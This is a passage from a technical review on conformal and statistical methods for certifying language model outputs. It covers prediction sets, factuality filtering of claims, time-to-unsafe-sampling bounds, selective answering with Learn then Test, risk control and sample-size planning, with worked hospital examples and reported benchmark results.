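| Task | Coverage target | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
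| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ's average coverage was at or just above the target on all three tasks. Each task had only 250 or 300 prompts, half of them used for calibration, and the results varied considerably between random splits. CPQ's 16% on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The comparison also somewhat favours CPQ, because the older methods were not designed to use the extra entry sparingly.

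### A reliability level from repeated answers

Some teams want one number that helps them decide whether to deploy a system. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a procedure that asks the system each question perhaps ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by size. A person then checks the top answer on a random batch of 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is

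(number of questions whose top answer is correct) / (n + 1).

GPT-4.1 earned 94.6% on GSM8K and 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano earned 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The paper's title refers to AI agents, but the experiments test systems that answer single questions, so they don't show how the method performs on long, multi-step tasks.

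Taking the most common answer removes some of the randomness in individual replies. If the right answer comes up 70% of the time, 58 independent draws are enough to make it the most common with 99% probability. But extra draws also make a wrong answer almost certain to be the most common if the model gives it 70% of the time. Mouzouni's calibration reveals such consistent errors because a person compares the most common answer with the truth.

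The same ranking can produce prediction sets. The score is the rank of the correct answer, or infinity if no draw contains it. If the calibrated threshold is 2, the system returns the two most common answers to every question. Mouzouni also describes a score that adds up the frequencies of the answers, so that questions with more varied answers get larger sets. With either score, the sets cannot include an answer that the system never produced, and Mouzouni acknowledges that coverage falls short of the target when there are too many questions the system cannot answer. Mouzouni presents the rank score as the first to give a conformal guarantee without access to model internals, but Wang and colleagues' account suggests that LofreeCP and ConU came earlier.

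Mouzouni calls the reliability level a lower bound on how often the top answer will be correct, but that claim is too strong for a single calibration batch. The conformal theorem requires the team to fix the error level before seeing the calibration results, whereas the reliability level is computed from them. On average, the reliability level is slightly below the top answer's true accuracy, but in any one batch it may be higher. With 99 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, it exceeds 90% about a third of the time.

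A team that wants a lower limit on accuracy it can rely on should use the Clopper-Pearson bound from the earlier section. If 47 of 50 top answers are correct, the reliability level is 47/51, or 92%, but the 95% lower confidence bound on the accuracy is 85%.

Mistakenly splitting one answer into several groups makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. Merging a wrong answer with a right one is more serious, because the group may count as correct even though the user sees the wrong answer. The person checking the batch should therefore see exactly the text that users will see.

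### How many draws before an unsafe output

Repeated sampling can also expose users to harmful answers. A prompt that produces a toxic reply once in 1,000 independent draws will usually look safe in a short test, but a service that runs it thousands of times will probably produce one. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a number L for each prompt such that, for at least 90% of prompts, the first unsafe reply comes on draw L or later. For the example prompt, the largest L that holds with at least 90% probability is 106.

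Most tests end before anything unsafe appears. If 50 draws are all safe, the team knows only that the first unsafe reply comes after the 50th draw. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt conformal methods from that field.

The team first trains a model to predict, from a prompt's text, how many replies can be drawn before one is unsafe. To calibrate these predictions within a budget, the team selects each calibration prompt for testing with a known probability. A selected prompt gets enough draws to check its predicted bound, up to a maximum, and the others get none. Dividing each observed failure by the prompt's selection probability corrects for the skipped prompts, as in the earlier correction for judges with uneven human review. The team has to choose the number of draws before seeing any replies.

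With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the bounds hold for a share of future prompts of at least

1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n ),

where *n* is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight that any prompt can receive. A prompt tested with probability 1/10 has a weight of 10. With 19,900 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 3 points if every prompt is tested and 18 points if γ is 10. A small budget can therefore reduce a nominal 90% to a guarantee of about 72%.

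Actual coverage can be much closer to the target. Davidov and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, using 99,442 sentence openings from a toxicity benchmark as prompts and generating about 30 million completions. Their method stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget tested, and its bounds became higher and more useful as the budget grew. A simpler plan that ignored the prompt when setting the number of draws gave invalid bounds at small budgets. These results depend on the accuracy of the automated classifier that labeled completions as toxic.

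The method allows successive replies to the same prompt to depend on one another, as they do when an attacker revises a request after each refusal. The prompts must still be independent draws from one source. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a team can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume 90% of those bounds will hold.

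## Removing doubtful claims from long answers

Prediction sets suit short answers, such as three possible diagnoses for a clinician to compare. When a patient asks how to take a medicine, the answer may be a paragraph with a dozen claims, and a set of ten such paragraphs would be of little use even if one were guaranteed to be entirely right. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead keep a single answer and delete the claims most likely to be wrong. Their method, conformal factuality, works with any model that returns text and guarantees that everything left in the answer is correct at least a chosen fraction of the time.

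### From labelled claims to a threshold

A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim then gets a score. In this section a high score means little doubt, the reverse of the scores used for prediction sets. To compute one score that worked well, Mohri and Hashimoto asked the model the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.

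Filtering at a threshold *t* keeps only the claims that score above *t*. If people have labelled the claims in an answer, the team can find its lowest safe threshold, which is the lowest *t* at which every kept claim is true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if the answer has no false claims. The team finds this threshold for each of *n* labelled answers and takes the *k*th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as in split conformal prediction.

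Suppose the hospital has 19 labelled answers and wants a 90% guarantee, so k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Six of the answers contain no false claims, so their thresholds are 0. The two highest thresholds are 0.71 and 0.86, which makes 0.71 the 18th smallest. The hospital uses it to filter a new answer about paracetamol, a common painkiller:

| Claim | Score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol relieves pain and fever | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
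| Healthy adults can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| Many cold and flu remedies also contain it | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Taking too much can damage the liver | 0.66 | Yes | No |
| It reduces swelling as well as ibuprofen does | 0.40 | No | No |

The hospital can't see the third column, because nobody has labelled the new answer. But like the others, that answer has a lowest safe threshold (here 0.40). If all 20 answers are exchangeable, there is at least an 18/20 chance that the new answer's threshold is no higher than the 18th smallest of the other 19. In that case, every claim the filter keeps is true.

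### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is the probability that all the kept claims in an answer are correct, averaged over prompts and calibration sets, so one false claim makes the whole answer a failure. If an answer keeps 20 claims and their errors are independent, each claim must be about 99.5% likely to be correct for the whole answer to reach 90%. The filter often has to delete many claims to meet this requirement.

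In these guarantees, a claim is "correct" if the labellers marked it correct. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the data themselves, using Google to check claims, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. A team that accepted unverifiable claims would usually get a lower threshold and keep more text, but its 90% guarantee would be weaker because it would count those claims as correct. Several later studies used language models as labellers, so their guarantees are relative to the models' labels, which are sometimes wrong.

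The guarantee doesn't cover what the filter leaves out. In the example, the patient still learns the maximum dose but no longer sees the warning about liver damage. A model usually then rewrites the remaining claims as a paragraph, and the labels on the separate claims apply to that paragraph only if the rewriting neither adds nor drops a claim. The hospital can avoid this second problem by showing patients the claims as a list.

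Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, using 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Only 25% to 30% of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, filtering removed about a quarter of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it removed about 10% of the claims and raised the share from roughly 75% to roughly 90%.

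When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each set of 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the calibration sets were small.

### Levels that vary with the prompt

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of this method. A single threshold can meet its target on average while failing more often on some topics. For example, the paper found that filtered biographies were less likely to be correct when few people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The filter also removes many true claims.

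Their first change is to let the threshold depend on features of the prompt and the answer. They fit it by quantile regression, which penalises a threshold *g* for missing an answer's lowest safe threshold *s*:

penalty = (1 − α)(s − g) if g is below s, and α(g − s) if g is above s.

At α = 10%, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. Minimising the total penalty sets *g* to the 90th percentile of the safe thresholds if *g* must be the same for every prompt, or to each group's own 90th percentile if *g* can differ between groups of prompts. To make the guarantee hold at a finite sample size, Cherian and colleagues include the new answer in the fit. Its safe threshold is unknown, so they consider every possible value and filter at the highest one that does not exceed the threshold fitted with it. The guarantee then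 holds within each group specified in advance. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same kind of regression to sets of sampled answers.

The second change lets the error level α vary too. Cherian and colleagues give the example of asking how often people need a shingles vaccine. At 90% confidence, the original method removes almost the whole answer. When they lower the confidence level to 63%, almost all of it survives. The system learns from a separate part of the data which level keeps at least 70% of the claims in each prompt's answer, and the regression then uses that prompt's α in the penalty.

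A stated level of 63% is only useful if it is accurate. The theorem ensures this on average for groups of prompts and ranges of levels that the team chooses beforehand. For example, among vaccine questions with a stated level between 60% and 65%, the share of filtered answers with no false claims will also be in that range. Finer groups and ranges make the guarantee more informative, but they also slow the calculation and can cause the filter to delete more.

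The third change improves the scores. Cherian and colleagues learn a weighted combination of four existing scores, choosing the weights that keep the most claims. Changing the weights changes both the scores and the calibrated threshold, so the training procedure has to account for both. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the learned score kept 39% of claims at a fixed level of 90%, compared with 24% for Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score. One of the four scores uses token probabilities, so a team with text-only access would have to leave it out.

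When the level could also vary between answers, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, with stated levels from 50% to 85%. At the 50% level, about half the answers still contain a false claim.

### Learned thresholds and several models

The hospital may not know in advance which groups of questions need different thresholds. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the threshold from a numerical summary of the prompt. The method divides every claim's score by this prediction, then uses separate data to calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. Good predictions bring coverage closer to the target for each kind of prompt, but only the overall coverage is guaranteed.

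They tested this on eight categories of long answers from the language model Mistral 7B, aiming for 80% of the filtered answers to be entirely correct. A single threshold achieved 86% for inventions but only 73% for landmarks, while the learned thresholds achieved 81% and 79%. Across all eight categories, the learned thresholds reduced the average distance from the target from 3.6 to 0.9 points. Separate thresholds for each category reduced it to 0.3 points, so they are the better choice when the category of each prompt is known.

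The learned thresholds did not keep more text. Both versions deleted about 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four claims per answer on average. A threshold only sets where to cut the ranking given by the scores, so if true and false claims are mixed in that ranking, a strict target removes many of both. The scores in this experiment also need token probabilities.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the ranking by asking three language models how likely each claim is to be true and combining their estimates. The models often disagree about which claims are false, so one can catch errors that another misses. The method needs only a numerical estimate from each model, so it works through an ordinary interface.

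Noh and colleagues also change how the filter uses the scores. They rank the claims from most to least likely and multiply their probabilities one by one, stopping before the product falls below a calibrated threshold. For the paracetamol answer, the products are 0.97, 0.89, 0.71, 0.47 and 0.19, so a threshold of 0.45 would keep the first four claims. Multiplication makes the filter stricter with long answers. If 20 claims each have a score of 0.80, the original filter with its threshold of 0.71 keeps all 20, although the chance that they are all true would be about 1% if their errors were independent. The new filter with a threshold of 0.45 keeps only three. The guarantee doesn't require independent errors.

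The table shows the average share of claims that each method kept on a medical benchmark (MedLFQA) and a set of biographies (WikiBio). The version of Cherian and colleagues' method in this comparison uses a fixed level:

| Benchmark | Target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| MedLFQA | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
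| MedLFQA | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| WikiBio | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| WikiBio | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| WikiBio | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

The figures for the original method look too pessimistic. Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of claims at a 90% target with the frequency score on questions from the same medical benchmark, so the 2% in the table is probably due in large part to the scores used in this comparison. The effect of a stricter target is clearer. Raising it from 80% to 95% more than halved the surviving text for every method that kept much text at 80%.

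### Reasoning that builds on earlier steps

Deleting claims one at a time works badly for reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. A boy has 90 cards, including 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the model has to find what percentage of his cards are now water cards. It correctly counts 32 water cards but computes the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, leaving out the 8 he lost, so it answers 31% instead of 33%.

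A program that scores each step for risk gave the wrong total 0.473, well above the calibrated limit of 0.156. It gave the final answer, 31%, a score of 0.000, presumably because that answer follows from the steps just before it. A filter that applied the limit to each step separately would delete the wrong total but keep the wrong final answer.

Cheung and colleagues' method, CROP, keeps only the opening steps, stopping before the first one whose risk score exceeds a limit λ. To set λ, the team needs labelled reasoning traces and takes the largest value for which

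(1 + number of calibration traces whose kept opening contains an error) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration traces and α = 5%, at most four of the kept openings are allowed to contain an error. A new trace's opening then contains an error with probability at most 5%, averaged over traces and calibration sets. The traces must be exchangeable, but the steps within a trace can depend on one another in any way.

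CROP discards everything after the cut, including steps that may be correct, and a person or model can continue from the steps it keeps. In the example, it kept the first two steps, and a model that continued from them reached 33%. At 5% risk, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole traces. On GSM8K it kept 81.6% compared with 77.9%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

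The method needs an interface that returns the reasoning steps. Its guarantee applies only to the opening steps it keeps, which may end before the final answer. If the user wants only that answer, those steps are mainly useful as a starting point for a second attempt.

### Empty and insufficient answers

All the methods that filter text can meet their target by returning nothing, since an empty answer contains no false claims. A rule that deleted nine in ten answers and left the rest unchanged would satisfy a 90% guarantee without checking any facts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters when a model also receives reference documents, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its experiments used biographies, mathematics problems and search queries, and assumed that the right document was always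 available.

They propose measures that take empty answers into account:

- The non-empty rate is the share of filtered answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of those non-empty answers in which every claim is correct.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of all answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering.

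The share of non-empty answers that are free of false claims can be well below the advertised level. Suppose the hospital's filter meets its 90% target exactly, but leaves 40% of answers empty. Empty answers contain no false claims, so all the failures are among the remaining 60%, and one in six of the answers that patients read contains a false claim. If 80% were empty, it would be one in two.

The last two measures distinguish failures caused by the filter from those caused by the model. If 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering and 40 are sufficient afterwards, sufficient correctness is 40% and conditional sufficient correctness is 50%. The filter caused half of the 80 originally sufficient answers to fail. The model caused the other 20 failures, which no filter could have repaired.

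Chen and colleagues found that the filters kept few true claims at high targets with every scoring method they tried, and that some answers became empty. This agrees with the retention figures from Noh and colleagues and from Rubashevskii and colleagues, who used different models and scores. Giving the scorer the reference document helped, but using a larger language model as the scorer often didn't help. A scorer with 0.6 billion weights did as well as a 32-billion-weight scorer from the same family.

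On biographies, a much smaller model trained to check whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as or better than the language models. Chen and colleagues say it needs over 100 times less computation. Their estimates imply about 29 times less than the language model gpt-oss-20b for a single pass, or nearly 150 times less if gpt-oss-20b averages five responses per claim. Either way, the hospital could try several scorers that need little computation and choose the one that preserves the largest number of sufficient answers, provided it chooses using data kept separate from the calibration data.

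These results weaken the case that conformal factuality is ready to use, but they don't show that its guarantee is false. The guarantee concerns false claims, so a team that reports only the 90% figure leaves out how much it deleted to reach it. Also reporting the non-empty rate and sufficient correctness would fix that with little extra work.

### Calibrating on another model's claims

Labelling claims takes a lot of work, so a team might reuse a calibration set from an earlier model. Chen and colleagues tested this by using Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 outputs for each benchmark to calibrate a filter for answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For comparison, they also calibrated on Qwen3-4B's own answers to 50 prompts.

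With the GPT-4 data, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some of the document-checking scorers seemed to withstand the change, but only by keeping very few true claims. The scorers behaved differently again when Chen and colleagues switched to two other small models, so a team can't assume that a scorer that withstood one change will withstand the next.

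This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes exchangeability, because answers from two different models are not exchangeable. The frozen system in this method also includes the programs that split answers into claims and score them, so changing either program, like updating the model, requires newly labelled answers.

A harsher test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. A language model wrote the falsehoods and kept only those it judged it could have produced itself. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the proportion of falsehoods rose. When 25% of the true claims in the test answers were replaced, calibrating on answers with the same proportion replaced brought the share back towards the target, but many more answers became empty. Calibrating on answers with only 10% replaced left the share far below the target.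 Real updates are unlikely to add falsehoods this convincing, so the test is more useful for showing how the filter fails than for estimating how often it will.

### Lower levels or better scores

Cherian and colleagues let the guarantee level vary, which is one way to avoid empty answers. If a 90% guarantee would remove the whole answer, the system can keep most of the text and state a lower level. The reader then sees how far the guarantee was lowered to keep the extra text, whereas with a fixed 90% level the reader can't see what was lost in the deleted claims.

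Noh and colleagues object that lowering the guarantee's level to preserve text is unsuitable for medicine and other high-stakes uses. On WikiBio, they set the variable-level method to keep about as much text as their own method. It kept 26% of the claims, and 72% of its filtered answers were fully correct, compared with 28% and 90% for their method. Better scores can therefore preserve some of the text that lower levels would, without weakening the guarantee. But filtering with the better scores still removed almost three quarters of the claims at the 90% level, and a team could combine those scores with a variable level to keep more.

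The objection is strongest when patients read the answers directly. A patient who sees "63%" can't tell which statement to doubt, and in the shingles example the filter removed so little that the number mostly describes the original answer. A clinician who plans to check the answer anyway can use the number to decide how carefully to read. For that clinician, a missing warning is worse than a doubtful sentence.

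The hospital could use both, showing patients only the answers with a stated level of at least 80% and sending the rest to a clinician. The accuracy guarantee would still apply to the answers patients see if the hospital had made "80% or higher" one of the ranges before calibrating. The hospital would need enough labelled answers in that range, but the highest stated levels on the medical questions in Cherian and colleagues' experiment were only about 85%.

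## Answering only when the error rate can be certified

Filtering gives every user part of an answer. Selective answering instead returns some answers whole and abstains on the other requests, leaving them to a person. The hospital might let the model sort the messages it seems sure about and send the rest to clinicians. The hospital then needs a limit on the error rate among the answers it uses, which a prediction set's average coverage doesn't provide.

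### Why errors collect among selected answers

Candès gives an example from drug discovery. A model predicts how strongly each candidate drug binds to a target and attaches an interval to each prediction. Researchers pick the drugs whose whole interval lies above the threshold of interest. The intervals had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the intervals for the selected drugs were wrong.

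The hospital could get the same result from prediction sets with 99% coverage. Out of 10,000 messages, about 100 would have a set that omits the correct urgency level. Suppose staff respond immediately to the 250 messages whose set contains only "emergency". A routine message gets onto that list only if its set is wrong, so errors concentrate there, an effect Candès calls the winner's curse. If 80 of the 100 wrong sets are on the list, 32% of the alerts are false. The 99% guarantee still holds because it averages over all 10,000 messages.

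A model's own decision about when to answer can't safely replace a statistical guarantee. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, report that language models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they can't solve. They trained models to choose between answering a question and handing it off to a stronger system. One trained version of Qwen3-4B chose to answer 82.4% of mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But 21% of its decisions were wrong, because it attempted some questions it couldn't solve and handed off others it could. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions cut this to about 12%. A team can use such a decision as a score but still has to calibrate it.

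### Testing one threshold at a time

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. For selective answering, the procedure is:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, fix the system, the score, the highest acceptable error rate α, the permitted chance δ of a false certificate, and a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest.
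2. At the strictest threshold, find the *n* calibration examples that the system would answer, and count the *k* wrong answers among them.
3. Compute F(k; n, α), the probability of *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the same binomial sum that gives the Clopper-Pearson bound.
4. If the result is at most δ, the threshold passes. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next threshold, and stop at the first failure.
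5. Deploy the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

In the hospital's case, the score could be the number of times the model gives the same urgency level when asked 20 times. With 1,000 labelled messages, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the results might be:

| Minimum agreement | Messages answered | Wrong answers | Most errors that would pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 200 | 5 | 12 | Pass |
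| 19 of 20 | 400 | 18 | 29 | Pass |
| 18 of 20 | 600 | 41 | 47 | Pass |
| 17 of 20 | 800 | 73 | 65 | Fail |

The hospital deploys the threshold of 18 and can then state with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the answers the system returns will be wrong. The last threshold fails even though its observed error rate is 9.1%, because a system with a true error rate of 10% would do at least that well about 22% of the time.

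The hospital ran four tests without correcting for how many it ran. This is safe for much the same reason as in probably approximately correct labelling. The procedure can deploy an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Here the argument works even if the error rate goes up and down as the threshold loosens, but the team must choose the order of the tests without using the calibration data.

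Starting with too strict a threshold can waste the whole calibration set. At α = 10% and δ = 5%, a threshold must return at least 29 answers to pass, even if all of them are correct, so the procedure ends at the first threshold if it returns only 20. In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that returned fewer than 25 calibration examples. A team can also start from several points on the list and divide δ among them. If it divides δ among all the thresholds instead, it can test them in any order and use whichever passing threshold it prefers.

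The same method can enforce several limits at once. The team computes a p-value for each limit and uses the largest, so a setting passes only if the evidence supports every limit. For example, the hospital could require an error rate of at most 10% among returned answers and limit how often the system abstains on ordinary messages.

### Limiting the average loss

Some mistakes are worse than others. If the model has to list the symptoms a patient mentions, missing one of five is better than missing four. Conformal risk control limits the expected size of a loss that measures how bad such a mistake is. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the loss is the share of true labels that a system leaves out.

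The method needs a control setting λ for which more caution never increases the loss. In the symptom example, the system becomes more cautious by including symptoms it is less sure about, and a longer list can't miss more symptoms. If losses lie between 0 and *B*, the team picks the least cautious λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example *i*. With 99 examples, *B* = 1 and α = 10%, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9. The expected loss on the next request is then at most 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss is simply 1 when a prediction set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, this is split conformal prediction.

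The extra *B* is the worst possible loss on the new request, and it stands in for the actual loss, which is still unknown. If the team knew the actual loss, it could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. By exchangeability, the new request's expected loss at that setting would also be at most α. The actual rule uses *B* instead, so its setting is never less cautious. Since extra caution can't increase the loss, the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α.

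The error rate among returned answers doesn't meet this condition, because it can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If a system returns ten answers, one of them wrong, a stricter threshold that removes five correct answers raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. Conformal risk control can instead limit the share of all requests that receive a wrong answer, since abstaining more often can't raise that share. This guarantee is much weaker, because a system that answers 10% of requests and gets half of those answers wrong still meets a 5% limit.

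*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the team set. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but *Conformal Risk Control* warns that the repair is powerful only when the original loss already nearly meets the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition matters because it makes the chosen setting stable when one example is removed, and extends the guarantee to other procedures that are stable enough.

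### Limiting the bad share of a batch

Conformal selection decides which outputs in a new batch to release. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies it to large pretrained models. An output is "aligned" if it meets a criterion the user chose, such as agreement with a radiologist's report. The method limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of released outputs that are not aligned. The share counts as 0 when the method releases nothing.

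The team splits its labelled data in two. It uses one part to train a score that predicts whether an output is good, and the other for calibration. Each new output gets a p-value,

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs with at least as high a score) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few bad outputs score so well. The team then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the FDR. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest of the *m* p-values in the batch is at most αk/m, and releases the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values.

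Suppose a hospital has 499 calibration messages and a batch of 1,000 new ones, and 24 bad calibration answers score at least as high as the 500th-best new answer. That new answer's p-value is (24 + 1)/(499 + 1), or 5%, which equals its limit of 10% × 500/1,000. If no lower-ranked answer meets its own limit, the hospital releases the top 500. At the calibration rate of 24 in 499, about 48 of the 1,000 new answers would be bad and score high enough to be released, which is roughly 10% of the 500.

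The FDR is an average over calibration sets and batches, so the error rate in a particular batch can be higher. If every answer in a batch is wrong, the method can meet a 5% limit by releasing nothing 95% of the time, but any answers it releases are wrong. For a batch of one message, the FDR is the probability that the system releases a wrong answer, which is the same weak guarantee described above for conformal risk control. The hospital should therefore collect messages into large batches if it can wait, or use Learn then Test if it needs a fixed threshold for messages as they arrive.

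Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older language models. About half of OPT-13B's answers were wrong, as were about a quarter of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's. The FDR stayed within the target for both. At a 5% target, the method released about half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost nothing from OPT. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for the method to release a fairly large share of the correct answers.

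The comparison was a simpler rule that releases an answer if the model, when asked how likely the answer is to be right, gives a probability of at least 1 − α. This rule exceeded its target error rate and released fewer of the correct answers than the certified method did. Scores based on how much the wording of the model's repeated answers overlapped were among the most informative, and a team can compute them from text alone.

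The method also controlled the FDR on chest X-ray reports, with lower power. A report counted as good if an automated labeller gave it the same labels as the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller's results can differ from human evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors would accept the released reports at the stated rate.

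The three methods make different promises:

| Method | Quantity it limits | Kind of guarantee | Sampling assumption | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test | Error rate among returned answers | Holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set | Independent draws | Fixed order of thresholds, or a correction for their number |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next request | Average over calibration sets and requests | Exchangeability | More caution must never increase the loss |
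| Conformal selection | Expected share of bad outputs among those released | Average over calibration sets and batches | Exchangeability | Weak for very small batches |

Learn then Test fits the hospital best because it limits the error rate of the particular threshold the hospital deploys. However, the procedure may end without a certificate.

### How many examples a certificate takes

The planning calculation that Priye and colleagues propose, mentioned in the section on sampling, gives the probability that a certificate will be available. Let e\* be the largest number of errors that passes the test, that is, the largest *e* with F(e; n, α) ≤ δ. If the system's true error rate among returned answers is *r*, the number of errors in the sample follows a binomial distribution with rate *r*, so

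probability of a certificate = F(e\*; n, r).

This explains the earlier figure of 179 examples for a system with a true error rate of 5%. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the test allows at most 11 errors in 179 returned answers. The system makes about 9 errors on average, and 11 or fewer about 80% of the time.

If the hospital wants a separate certificate for each of fifty groups, it can apply the earlier correction for the number of candidates and test each group at δ/50, or 0.1%. Each group then needs 450 returned examples, of which at most 26 may be wrong. The requirement grows slowly with the number of groups:

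| Groups certified separately | Returned examples needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 |
| 50 | 450 |
| 500 | 600 |

The gap between the true error rate and the limit has a much larger effect on the number of examples needed. At a true error rate of 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples, or about 670,000 in total. The test can distinguish 9% from 10% only if sampling error is well below one percentage point. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap one fifth as wide takes roughly 25 times as many examples, or about 30 times by the exact calculation.

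These figures count only returned answers. If a group accounts for 1% of messages and the system answers 60% of them, the hospital has to draw about 75,000 messages to get 450 returned answers from that group. The 80% also applies to each group separately, so on average ten of the fifty groups would still not get a certificate.

Planning on the average number of returned answers can be too optimistic. Priye and colleagues consider a system that answers half of all requests and makes no errors. With 58 calibration examples, it returns 29 answers on average, the minimum for a certificate at α = 10% and δ = 5%. But it reaches 29 only about 55% of the time, so the expected share of requests served under a certificate is 28%, not 50%.

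### Fewer groups or a different error budget

A team that can't certify fifty groups can merge some of them. Priye and colleagues used simulations to study how to choose the mergers. Their baseline balanced the amount of data in each merged group. Choosing with the true error rates raised the share of traffic served under a certificate by an average of 16 percentage points over that baseline. Choosing with estimated rates raised it by only 0.5 points, because it led to picking groupings that looked good by chance. Proposing groupings on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another recovered 6 points. Much of that gain came from trying varied groupings, since balanced groups formed in a random order did nearly as well.

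Merging groups can also make a certificate meaningless to the people who rely on it. Two groups of patients, for example, may have similar error rates and still need separate reports. Using requests to conversational assistants, Priye and colleagues merged groups only within each of 18 named scenarios. This restriction cut the share of requests answered by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 scenarios had any certified answers.

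The team can also divide δ unevenly, giving more of it to groups that are close to passing. The chance of any false certificate stays within δ as long as the team fixes the division before drawing the certification sample and the parts add up to at most δ. With estimated error rates, this raised the share served by only about 1 point on average, but it doesn't require changing the groups.

### Tool calls and content moderation

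Priye and colleagues applied the tests to two systems that decide whether to act automatically. In one, the language model Qwen2.5-14B chose a software function and its inputs, and a call succeeded if it passed a benchmark's official checker. In the other, a simple statistical classifier proposed comments to block as toxic. The table shows the average share of proposed actions that each system could take under a certificate, with a 10% chance of any false certificate:

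| System | Required precision | One certificate for everything | A certificate for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (4 categories) | 70% | 100% | 84% |
| Tool calls (4 categories) | 80% | 79% | 41% |
| Tool calls (4 categories) | 90% | 17% | 9% |
| Content moderation (5 categories) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
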